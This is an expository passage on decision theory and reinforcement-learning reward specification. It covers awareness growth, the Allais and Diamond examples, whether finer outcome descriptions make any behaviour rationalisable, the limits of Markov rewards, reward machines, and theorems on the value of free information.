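An agent may also notice a distinction it had never considered. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes two operations from Bradley's 2017 account of such growth in awareness. Refinement splits a possibility the agent already recognises, while expansion adds one it had overlooked. In both cases, the agent keeps the ratios between its old probabilities, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism.

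Suppose Savage's cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9 and rotten with probability 0.1. A refinement might split "rotten" into eggs that smell (0.07) and eggs that don't (0.03), which leaves the odds of good to rotten at nine to one. An expansion might add the possibility that somebody has boiled the egg. If the cook gives this a probability of 0.1, "good" falls to 0.81 and "rotten" to 0.09, and the odds are still nine to one.

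Refinement means the same here as it does for world models, and the agent can keep all of its old goals after it. The agent can also keep them after expansion, because it can still draw all of its old distinctions, but its old utility function has no value defined for new possibilities such as a boiled egg. Expansion becomes refinement if the agent starts with a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of", from which it later splits off new cases. Neither operation covers de Blanc's corridor, where an old cell has no exact counterpart in the new model.

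Reverse Bayesianism is too strict for some cases. By thinking about the ways eggs go bad, the cook might come to believe that rotten eggs are more common than they seemed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* lets the probability of a possibility change when it is split, so long as the agent doesn't expect that probability to rise or fall on average.

In 2021, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed two principles for agents who know their awareness will grow. The principle for beliefs is that an agent's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after its awareness grows. The principle for preferences is that a rational agent should not expect its ranking of the options to change.

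The second principle depends on what "expect" means. Suppose Jones values the convertible at 0.50 and the sedan at 0.45, and is about to read a review that will mention features he has never thought about. He thinks there is a 60% chance that it will lower his valuation of the convertible to 0.40 and a 40% chance that it will raise it to 0.65. The average is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.50, which is his current valuation, so he has already taken the review into account. Yet he will probably end up preferring the sedan. If "expect" means "think likely", Jones violates the principle, though he seems to have done nothing wrong. If it refers to averages, the only people who violate the principle are those who can predict which way their valuations will drift and have not yet adjusted them.

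Jones gains by reading the review before he buys. There is a 0.6 chance that the convertible's value to him falls to 0.40, in which case he can buy the sedan, worth 0.45, and a 0.4 chance that it rises to 0.65. His expected result is therefore 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.53, compared with 0.50 if he buys now. Savage similarly argued that free observations can't make an agent worse off in expectation, because it can always ignore them. London and Mohseni's theorem extends this to agents who refine their values.

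These principles cover how an agent should treat its present preferences when it knows that its model is incomplete, but not how it should evaluate a newly noticed distinction. For example, the cook who discovers that eggs can be boiled still has to decide how bad a boiled egg would be for the omelette.

### Choices that need finer outcomes

Some choices look irrational when we describe the outcomes coarsely and rational when we describe them finely. The most famous are due to the economist Maurice Allais. Savage presents them as lotteries with a hundred tickets, one of which will be drawn at random. (Later versions often use prizes of $1 million and $5 million, with the same odds.)

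| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune for a small chance of a larger one. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since the odds are nearly the same and the prize is five times as large.

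No utility function over money fits both preferences. To see this, set the utility of nothing to 0. Let a be the utility of $500,000 and b the utility of $2,500,000. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

a > 0.10b + 0.89a, which means that 0.11a > 0.10b.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.10b > 0.11a.

The two conditions contradict each other, whatever a and b are.

Savage admits that he had both preferences when he first saw the example. He then drew up the table and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. His *sure-thing principle* is that a choice between two options should not depend on cases in which they give the same result. Only tickets 1 to 11 should therefore matter, and on those tickets Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage decided that he preferred Gamble 3 after all, and that his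 first reaction had been an error. He compares himself to a man who adds a $93.85 radio to his order for a new car because the difference in price seems trifling, and then realises that he would never buy that radio for a car he already owned.

Other people keep their preferences after seeing the table, and they can object that it leaves something out. Someone who draws ticket 1 in Gamble 2 wins nothing after giving up a guaranteed $500,000, whereas someone who draws it in Gamble 4 would probably have won nothing anyway. If these are different outcomes, Gambles 2 and 4 no longer match on tickets 1 to 11, and Savage's argument fails.

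Let r be the utility of "nothing, after giving up a certain $500,000". The condition for preferring Gamble 1 becomes

a > 0.10b + 0.89a + 0.01r, which means that r < 11a − 10b.

Preferring Gamble 4 still requires 11a − 10b to be negative. An agent can therefore have both preferences if losing in this way is sufficiently worse for it than winning nothing in the ordinary way. For example, if a = 1, b = 1.2 and r = −2, Gamble 1 is worth 1.00 and Gamble 2 0.99, while Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 and Gamble 4 0.12.

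The regret can be small. If b is 1.11, any r below −0.1 is enough. But some regret is necessary, and a model that records only the agent's money can't represent it, because it puts getting nothing with regret and getting nothing without regret in the same state.

The economist Peter Diamond published another case in 1967, about fairness. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. The doctor is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the dose" and "Ben gets the dose", the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two, so it can't be higher than both. No utility function over these outcomes fits the doctor's preference. One does fit if the outcomes include how the patient was chosen. For example, a dose given by the doctor's choice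 could have a utility of 1, and a dose given by coin toss a utility of 1.1.

Here the additional detail is a memory of how the outcome came about. A doctor who valued fair draws but forgot each toss as soon as it was over would keep tossing, because after Ann won, the doctor would again seem to face a choice between handing her the dose and tossing a coin. If the doctor's model records that Ann won a fair draw, another toss would not make the outcome any fairer.

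Savage's version of the theory has trouble with such outcomes. It assumes that every outcome has a *constant act*, an act that produces it in every state. A constant act for "Ann gets the dose by a fair draw" would be a fair draw that Ann was certain to win. *Savage, Leonard James* notes that the theory can't treat risk as a consequence of an act, because risk arises only when an act's result varies from state to state.

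Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, give a more ordinary example, in which a traveller goes to the airport and the flight may have been cancelled. A constant act would require the traveller to arrive by plane at the usual time even if it has. Such impossible acts become more common as outcomes are described in more detail. Gaifman and Liu prove that the theory needs only two constant acts, of different value, if it assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly criticises Savage's theory for requiring agents to rank clearly impossible acts, and favours Jeffrey's theory because it assumes less. So when a fine preference seems to conflict with decision theory, the conflict may come from an assumption of one particular theory.

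### The charge that any behaviour fits

If we can reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility theory by splitting an outcome, we can presumably do the same for any other choices. Savage recognized this danger and gave the example of a pilot who performs a stunt that risks his life, apparently for nothing. The theory can easily explain the stunt as advertising if the pilot needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. It can also explain the stunt, though less convincingly, if he needs to prove his courage to himself. Savage says that such reinterpretation, carried far enough, saves the theory by making it tautological. He adds that there is no firm rule about when to stop, and that physicists have likewise kept the law of conservation of energy true partly by how they define new kinds of energy.

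In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice's choices form a cycle. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. No utility function over the three holidays fits these choices. But if the description of each outcome includes the alternative that Maurice turned down, there are six outcomes, and we can give a utility of 1 to each one he chooses and 0 to each one he rejects.

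This trick works for every pattern of choice, so anything an agent could do fits some utility function over "this option when that one was available". Few patterns fit a utility function over the options themselves. Five options can be paired in 10 ways, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of strict choice between pairs. Only 120 of them, the number of ways to rank five options, fit such a function. With ten options, the share falls to about one pattern in 9.7 million.

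In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah made the same point about agents whose utility functions are defined over whole histories of the world. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each history in which the agent always follows the policy and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the policy then maximises expected utility, even if it is a robot that only twitches, as in Shah's example. He concluded that behaviour that maximises some expected utility isn't enough to show that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

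None of this affects the proof that a finer model can express more preferences, but it could make the result uninteresting. If the possible goals include one for every possible behaviour, then knowing that an agent has one of these goals gives no information about what it will do.

One answer is that Shah's argument lets the theorist choose the outcomes, while an agent can only hold preferences that its own model can express. Both heating agents behave in a way that fits a utility function of Shah's kind. But his function depends on what the agent does, and neither heating model records the agent's actions, so neither agent could have that goal. (A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is expressible in any model, and it also fits all behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good.)

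This answer fails once a model includes the agent's own actions, as many useful models do. Shah's utility function can then be expressed in the model, but the agent may still not hold it. To evaluate its options with that function, the agent would first have to work out what its policy prescribed, and it would then already know what to do. The policy would be guiding its choices, and the utility function would only restate the policy.

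Broome's own reply, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to limit which distinctions count. The theory then treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can defend his choices if it is rational to mind staying at home more when he has turned down the mountains. If it isn't, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are inconsistent. Diamond's doctor has a strong case under this test, because most people think fairness matters. Someone who preferred Rome to the mountains only on even-numbered dates would fail the test.

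If Broome is right, decision theory can no longer be neutral about what people want. Bradley says his own project requires only that preferences be consistent and doesn't tell anyone what to value. On Broome's view, we can't tell whether preferences are consistent until we have decided which differences it is rational to care about. The Allais choices show how hard that can be. Savage thought he had made a mistake, but someone who would be tormented by having given up $500,000 can reasonably say that Savage's table omits the torment. Broome's test is also a test of rationality, so it doesn't change which goals can be expressed. An agent could have a preference about even-numbered dates even if that preference were irrational.

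Another way to restore some content is to require simple utility functions. This excludes a function that lists Maurice's choices one by one, but it doesn't exclude the twitching robot, since "1 for twitching" is very simple. A better test compares the utility function with a direct description of the behaviour. "Twitch" and "maximise twitching" are about equally long, so the robot's utility function explains nothing that its policy doesn't. The goal of a warm room, together with the fine heating model, explains what the agent does with a boiler, a lamp and an open window, while a list of the agent's habits would need a new entry for each.

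If we measure a goal's simplicity by its length, the result depends on the language we write the goal in, as Coste-Marquis and colleagues' work on succinctness shows. Real goals also may not be simple. A person who cares about many separate things may need a long utility function, and a strong bias towards short ones would discard the finer preferences that a detailed model makes possible.

The most useful requirement is that a utility function should predict choices it was not fitted to. When we split an outcome to fit the Allais choices, we went from one free number to two and had only two choices to explain, so the fit is weak evidence that the person feels regret. But if we keep the values a = 1, b = 1.2 and r = −2, we can predict what the same person will do in other choices.

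Suppose we offer her a certain $500,000 or a 90% chance of $2,500,000. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.88, less than the 1 for the certain $500,000, so she should take the certain money. If we divide both chances by ten, she chooses between a 10% chance of $500,000 and a 9% chance of $2,500,000. Neither choice gives up anything certain, so the values are 0.10 and 0.108, and she should choose the chance at the larger prize. No utility function over money predicts both choices, because dividing both chances by ten would leave its ranking unchanged. If she instead turns down the certain $500,000 for the gamble, these numbers are wrong. We could split the outcomes again to fit that choice, but we would have no reason to believe the new description until it correctly predicted a further choice.

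## Theorems on reward functions and the agent's state

A utility function can assign a value to a whole history, but for most agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the reward at each step depends only on the agent's current state and action. If a goal depends on something that happened earlier, the state has to contain a record of it.

The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy's value is its expected discounted total,

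V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …].

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests how far this holds when the reward is Markov.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In their set-up, a designer called Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner called Bob through a reward function. They define a task in three ways:

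- A *set of acceptable policies*. All the acceptable policies must tie for the highest value, and every other policy must have a lower one.
- An *ordering of policies*. Alice may call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and the values must follow her ordering.
- An *ordering of trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The discounted total reward of each sequence must follow the ordering.

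For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. The proof is short if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let pᵢ be the discounted total reward from always taking action i in the first state, and qⱼ the total from always taking action j in the second. The policy that combines them has the value Vᵢⱼ = pᵢ + qⱼ, so

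V₁₂ + V₂₁ = p₁ + q₂ + p₂ + q₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The same arithmetic prevents an additive utility function from representing a preference for the sensor's reading to match the room. It also rules out an ordering of two-step trajectories that ranks those with two different actions highest. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition function doesn't help.

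A more natural example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never turns. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward based on the robot's position ranks those four above every other policy.

Some failures come from requiring all acceptable policies to have the same value. Suppose that in the two-state example every policy is acceptable except always taking action 2. By the equation above, if the three acceptable policies have the same value, the fourth has it too. If Alice lets the acceptable policies differ in value, she can give action 1 a higher reward in both states.

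A reward of 1 for each action a policy prescribes and 0 for any other makes that policy optimal, provided it is deterministic, meaning that it assigns one action to each state. Similarly, one can write a utility function for a robot that only twitches. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that if a task is just a policy, the question of whether a reward can express it is therefore trivial. The paper instead requires a reward to rank all policies correctly. The ranking of imperfect policies matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

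To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. They used linear programming to see whether a reward function could express each set, which works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also varied the number of states. They caution that such trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

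Suppose an agent cycles through n states in a fixed order and has two actions in each state. A reward function can make the first action optimal in a state, the second, or both, so reward functions can express exactly 3ⁿ sets of acceptable policies.

| States | Deterministic policies | Possible sets of acceptable policies | Expressible sets | Share expressible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
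| 2 | 4 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 3 | 8 | 255 | 27 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 | 81 | 0.12% |

Each new state triples the number of expressible sets, but the number of possible sets grows far faster, so the expressible share falls even though no goal is lost. When the new states come from refining a model, every old reward function and utility function carries over to the refined model.

### Adding memory to the state

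Suppose a robot starts in a hall between rooms A and B. It makes two trips a day, returning to the hall after each, and its owner wants it to visit A and then B. If its state is only its current room, it gets the same reward, a, on every trip to A and the same reward, b, on every trip to B. Let d be the discount on the second trip.

| Trips | Value if the state is only the room | Value if the state also records a visit to A |
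|---|---|---|
| A, then B | a + db | d |
| A, then A | a + da | 0 |
| B, then B | b + db | 0 |
| B, then A | b + da | 0 |

No Markov reward can rank "A, then B" above both two visits to A and two visits to B. If a and b are the rewards for visiting A and B, the first ranking requires b to be greater than a, and the second requires a to be greater than b.

One extra bit, recording whether the robot has visited A today, solves the problem. The owner can then give a reward of 1 when the robot leaves for B with the bit set, and 0 otherwise. The model now has six states instead of three, although one of them, being in A without having visited A today, never occurs.

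The bit also gives the robot new policies. Without it, the robot must choose between A and B with the same probabilities on both trips. If it chooses A with probability p, it completes the sequence with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With the bit, it can complete the sequence every day. The robot can set the bit from its own experience, whereas the agent with the finer heating model couldn't observe the room and so gained no new policies of this kind.

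Remembering k yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by 2ᵏ. A robot that must visit ten rooms in any order can be in 11 locations, including the hall, and must track up to 1,024 combinations of visited rooms, which gives up to 11,264 states. If the order is fixed, the robot only needs to remember how far through the list it is, which takes 11 × 11 = 121 states.

Choosing by hand what an agent should remember is often difficult. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, automated this choice for goals written in temporal logic, where a formula can describe the whole sequence of states so far rather than only the current one. The language set out in *Representing Rewards with PLTL* does this with two operators, "previously" and "since". An agent can keep track of "f since g" with only one bit, because the formula is true if g is true now, or if f is true now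 and the formula was true one step ago. The algorithm in *Rewarding Behaviors* converts a decision process with rewards of this kind into an equivalent one with a Markov reward, which standard methods can solve.

A more recent construction is the *reward machine*, which *RM-VLM* (2026) defines as having a finite set of machine states and moving between them according to which of a list of propositions are true. Each move gives a reward. For the robot, the machine needs three states: "waiting for A", "waiting for B" and "done". It gives a reward of 1 for moving from "waiting for B" to "done". The reward depends on the history of rooms, but it is Markov if the state combines the room with the machine state.

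*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as having just enough memory to make the reward Markov. In its example, a miner has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine's memory needs to record which metal the miner found but not the route. A standard reward machine can't represent a price that varies at random, and the paper proposes a version that can.

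The machine also depends on a labelling function, which determines which propositions are true in each state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that without suitable labels, a reward machine can't express even some Markov tasks. If no label distinguishes B from the hall, the machine can't reward the robot for entering B, however many machine states it has. As with the coarse heating model, memory of merged situations can't separate them. The paper proposes letting the machine read the environment's state directly.

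Having finitely many states also limits reward machines. According to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), ordinary reward machines are unsuitable for tasks that involve counting. A robot that had to visit A and B equally often over an unlimited period would need a machine state for every possible difference between the two counts. The paper extends the machines with a language that can store such numbers, and reports that agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively when they could see the monitor's state.

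An agent that relies on additional state still needs it after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) considers agents whose state includes the reward accumulated so far. Once such an agent stops receiving rewards, it can't update that total unless it has learned a model that predicts them.

### When preferences reduce to a Markov reward

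In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and require these preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, which are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their ranking. Continuity means that some mixture of the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

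The four conditions guarantee a utility function u over histories. We can turn it into rewards by paying the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of its history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. To make it Markov, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Put in terms of utility, adding the same step t before two continuations A and B multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

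u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when the utility of a history has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the first step and h is the rest of the history. The discount may differ from step to step, which is more flexible than the usual constant γ.

The robot's goal fails the fifth condition if its observations show only the room. A trip to A alone and a trip to B alone are both worth 0, but if we put a trip to A before each, "A, then A" is worth 0 and "A, then B" is worth 1. No factor turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. If the observations include the bit, setting off for B after visiting A is a different step from setting off for B without having visited A, so the two can have different rewards.

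Bowling and colleagues explain Abel's two-action counterexample in the same way. After action 1 the agent should prefer action 2, and after action 2 it should prefer action 1. A shared first step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. They report that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolved the counterexample by constructing new states. In the alternating environment, for example, the state could include the agent's last action, and the reward could be 1 for each change of action. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and both unacceptable ones are worth 0.

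Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this preference by assuming that policies are equally good if they produce the same distribution of histories. Extra memory can't help a reward function distinguish the two policies, because both give the agent the same things to remember. A designer may still have reason to care about the difference, since a robot that would smash the china in a locked room becomes dangerous if somebody unlocks the door.

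### Goals about risk, averages and possibilities

Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot express several other kinds of goal, one of which concerns risk. In their example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious agent might prefer the 5. Economists usually represent caution by applying a curved function, such as a square root, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can match the curved total on every possible trajectory when γ is at least 0.5, because if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, their totals can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant.

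Adding the running total to the state removes this obstacle. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its total, without discounting. If it starts with nothing, the certain 5 gives a utility of 2.24 and the gamble gives an average of 1.66, so it should play safe. If it already has 100, the certain 5 gives √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble gives an average of 10.27, so it should gamble. The same action therefore needs different rewards at different totals. With the total in its state, the agent can receive the increase in the square root at each step as its reward, and this reward is Markov.

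Memory doesn't help when an agent's goal depends nonlinearly on averages across histories. Suppose a heating agent must maximise comfort while keeping its average spending within a budget. Plan P provides 1 unit of comfort and costs exactly the budget. Plan Q provides 3 units but costs £1 over budget, and plan R provides none but costs £1 under budget. The agent should prefer P to Q, because Q breaks the budget. Now suppose it must choose between a coin toss over P and R and a coin toss over Q and R. The first provides 0.5 units of comfort on average. The second provides 1.5 and meets the budget on average, so the agent should now prefer the option with Q.

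This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can also violate continuity. Describing P, Q and R in more detail would make no difference, because the ranking depends on the odds. The designer would have to include the odds in the state, much as the outcomes in Diamond's doctor example had to record that the draw was fair.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a goal combining several expected totals only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes putting safety strictly before speed, meeting a constraint, and raising whichever total is lowest. The theorem keeps the set of states fixed, so it doesn't settle which of these goals a reward could express if the agent had more memory.

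The answer can depend on whether the preference is about actual or expected counts. Suppose a robot has time for one of two chores each day, and its owner wants the less frequent chore done as often as possible. If the owner cares about the actual counts at the end of the year, the robot can keep the counts in its state and alternate. If the owner cares about the expected counts, a robot that tosses a coin at the start of the year to choose one chore for the whole year is as good as one that alternates. As with Diamond's doctor, no utility function over histories fits this preference, because the coin toss leads to one of two equally bad years and so its expected utility would be as low as theirs.

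Skalse and Abate also study *modal* goals, which concern what is possible. A robot's owner may want it always to be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. In a single house, the owner can penalize the robot for entering any room from which it couldn't return. But the cellar door may lock behind the robot in one house and not in another, so no single reward for entering the cellar is right in both. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can express any modal goal in a given environment, but no single one can express it in every environment unless the goal doesn't depend on how the environment works.

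If the model records whether the cellar door locks, the two cellars are different states, and one reward function covers both houses. The robot needs a model of what its actions make possible rather than a longer memory. It must also be right about the lock.

### Limits of the language

All of these goals fail because of the states or the form of the reward, and sometimes a designer can change either one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the states and changes the reward. Each action earns several rewards, and a policy is acceptable if every total reaches its threshold. In the two-action counterexample, action 1 earns (0, 0), action 2 earns (1, −1), and the thresholds are 2 and −8. If the agent alternates between the states and γ = 0.9, always taking action 2 earns (10, −10), which misses the second threshold, and always taking action 1 earns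 (0, 0), which misses the first. The acceptable policies earn about (4.7, −4.7) and (5.3, −5.3), so each meets both thresholds.

Miura proves that this method can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, as long as no policy in one group visits states and takes actions exactly as often as a policy in the other. The method may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The guarantee does not cover policies that choose at random. For example, an agent that tosses a coin at every step earns (5, −5) and meets the thresholds, though it often repeats an action. Neither different thresholds nor additional rewards would exclude it without also excluding an acceptable policy, because its expected totals are always halfway between those of the two acceptable policies. If the agent remembers its last action, a reward for changing actions can exclude the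 coin-tossing policy, which would earn only 4.5 of the possible 9.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying goals. It holds the environment's states fixed and considers only policies that depend on the current state. For all 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether one formalism can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines can express every ranking that Markov rewards can, but no practical formalism can express all possible rankings.

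For example, a formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a history, so it can't put three guaranteed outcomes in strict order, which a Markov reward can do easily. But such a formula can express the goal of reaching B eventually, with no preference about when. A robot that tries the door to B with a probability of one in a thousand at each step will almost surely reach B, while one that never tries will fail. The value of a policy therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the probability of trying the door rises above zero. Reward machines can't reproduce such jumps, because a tiny change in the policy changes the expected reward only slightly.

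Long-run average reward also allows such jumps, but it ignores anything that happens only during a finite opening period. An owner who defined the robot's goal this way could not express a preference about its first week.

Utility functions over whole histories can express any goal that depends on what happened, including goals that would otherwise need unlimited memory, but they cannot express every ranking of policies. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a particular history to occur with a probability of at least 50%, and not caring how far above 50% it is. If a utility function makes that history better than the alternatives, a 90% chance of it is better than a 60% chance. A designer can express the threshold by applying a function to the average utility, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general.

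## Theorems linking model detail to capability

An agent with a more detailed world model can represent more goals, but the added detail alone doesn't make it better at achieving any of them. Some theorems show when more information, or a more detailed view of its options, should improve an agent's results. Others show that an agent can't achieve a wide range of goals without having learned an accurate model of its environment.

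### Free evidence

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. Suppose a heating agent values a warm room at 1 and a cold one at 0. The room is cold 40% of the time. Running the boiler guarantees a warm room but subtracts 0.30 from the agent's utility. An agent that can't check the room should always run the boiler, because its expected utility is 0.70 with the boiler on and 0.60 with it off. An agent that can check for free should run the boiler only when the room is cold, which gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.88.

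The general argument compares choosing an action a after seeing the evidence e with choosing it before:

Σ P(e) maxₐ E[u | a, e] ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) E[u | a, e].

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each possible piece of evidence, while on the right it picks one action for all cases. As in Savage's argument, the informed agent can always ignore the evidence, so it expects to do at least as well. It expects to do better only if some of the evidence would change its choice.

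| Accuracy of the agent's sensor | Best plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | Always run the boiler | 0.70 |
| 60% | Always run the boiler | 0.70 |
| 70% | Run the boiler after a cold reading | 0.74 |
| 90% | Run the boiler after a cold reading | 0.83 |
| 100% | Run the boiler after a cold reading | 0.88 |

The 60% sensor is useless here. Even after a warm reading, the room has only a 69% chance of being warm, so leaving the boiler off is worth 0.69, slightly less than running it.

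In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, whatever the agent wants and believes beforehand. This holds exactly when you could reproduce the worse source's signals by randomly altering the better one's, without looking at the true situation. For example, suppose a yes-or-no sensor is right 90% of the time. Flipping a random quarter of its readings produces a sensor that is right 70% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An agent with the 90% sensor can therefore imitate anything that an agent with the 70% sensor does. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, such as a thermometer in the bedroom and one in the study, since each is better for some decisions.

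A source that never makes mistakes sorts situations into groups and gives each group its own signal. Altering the signals can merge groups but can't split them. So one such source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when its grouping refines the other's, meaning that each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. The same condition determines whether one model can express every goal that another can.

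But Blackwell's and Good's theorems are about what an agent observes, and a model can become more detailed without the agent observing anything new. The heating model that tracks both the room temperature and the sensor reading uses the same sensor as the coarse model, so neither theorem guarantees that an agent using the more detailed model will do better.

A model that also tracks the reading from an hour ago is different, because the agent has seen that reading. Suppose the agent wants a warm reading an hour from now, a goal the coarse model can also express. If the reading has only just turned warm, the walls are still cold, and the reading will fall unless the boiler runs. If it was already warm an hour ago, it will stay warm without the boiler. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, a warm reading has utility 1, and running the boiler subtracts 0.30. An agent without the memory should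 then always run the boiler, for an expected utility of 0.70. An agent with the memory runs it only in the first case and gets 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. Both agents have the same goal, so the higher utility reflects greater capability.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* lists several conditions for Good's theorem. The agent must not have to give up anything it values to get the evidence. In the boiler example, a perfect check is worth at most 0.18, so an agent that gives up more than that for one makes a mistake. The agent must also expect to use the evidence as it now thinks best. Someone who tends to panic at bad news might not expect that. Finally, the agent's prior probabilities must meet some technical requirements.

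Another condition is that the agent's choice must not affect the probabilities of the states. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The player may also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the player treats her choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, as Jeffrey's rule allows. If she can't look inside, she takes only the closed box and expects $990,000. If she looks first, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor will probably have foreseen this, so her expectation falls to $11,000, and she would pay a lot to avoid looking even though looking is free.

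Free information can also do harm when other people respond to it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose two neighbours have £100 each, and a flood is about to wipe out the wealth of one of them, with either equally likely to be the victim. If the utility of wealth is its square root, an agreement to share the loss gives each a utility of √50, or about 7.1. Without the agreement, each has an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5. If a free public forecast named the victim before they signed, the other would have no reason to sign, so before the forecast is made, both expect it to leave them worse off.

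### Splitting options

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for agents that come to see their options in more detail. The agent notices that it can carry out an option A in two ways, B₁ and B₂. It then replaces A with the finer options "A and B₁" and "A and B₂" and values them separately.

Before the split, the agent doesn't know what values it will arrive at. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the two finer options, and q the probability that carrying out A would have meant the first. London and Mohseni assume a *reflection principle* similar to Steele and Stefánsson's, by which the agent's present value for A equals the value it expects to give A afterwards:

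U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

Suppose A is currently the agent's best option, and the agent thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ. The theorem is that the agent then expects its best option after the split to be worth strictly more than A is now. This follows because the larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, and is greater whenever the numbers differ and both have positive weight.

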